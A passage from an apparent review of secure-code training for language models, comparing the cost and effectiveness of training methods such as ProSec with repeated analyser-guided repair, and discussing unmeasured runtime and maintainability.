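Secure code needs slightly more tokens, about 6% more for BaxBench's web backends. Beyond these tokens, training adds no computation when the model answers, whereas methods that check and repair code have to run for every request. SecGent makes up to five model calls per program, plus the calls it uses to look up weaknesses.

Xu and colleagues compared training with repeated repair. They let the untrained Phi-3 revise any program that an analyser flagged:

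| Method | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 revisions | 31.4% |
| Up to 5 revisions | 26.3% |
| Up to 10 revisions | 19.4% |
| ProSec training, no revisions | 25.0% |

Judged by the analyser, training made code about as secure as five rounds of repair did, and ten rounds made it more secure than training did. The experiment doesn't show how many of the repaired programs worked.

The main results for SafeCoder, ProSec, REAL and SecCoderX don't include the programs' running time. Many fixes should add very little, since checking a path takes far less time than sending a file. Some defences, such as Django's fake password verification, are slow on purpose.

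These results also don't measure how hard the code is to read. Yao and colleagues come closest, with a separate experiment on maintainable code. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing functional tests and MyPy, a tool that checks whether a Python program uses types of data consistently. The share of programs that passed MyPy rose from 15.8% to 92.3%, and the share that worked rose from 59.0% to 66.7%. But they trained for maintainability and security on different tasks, and a program that passes MyPy can still be hard to follow. Redundant checks, for example, could make a program take longer to review even if it passed MyPy and withstood every attack in a test set.
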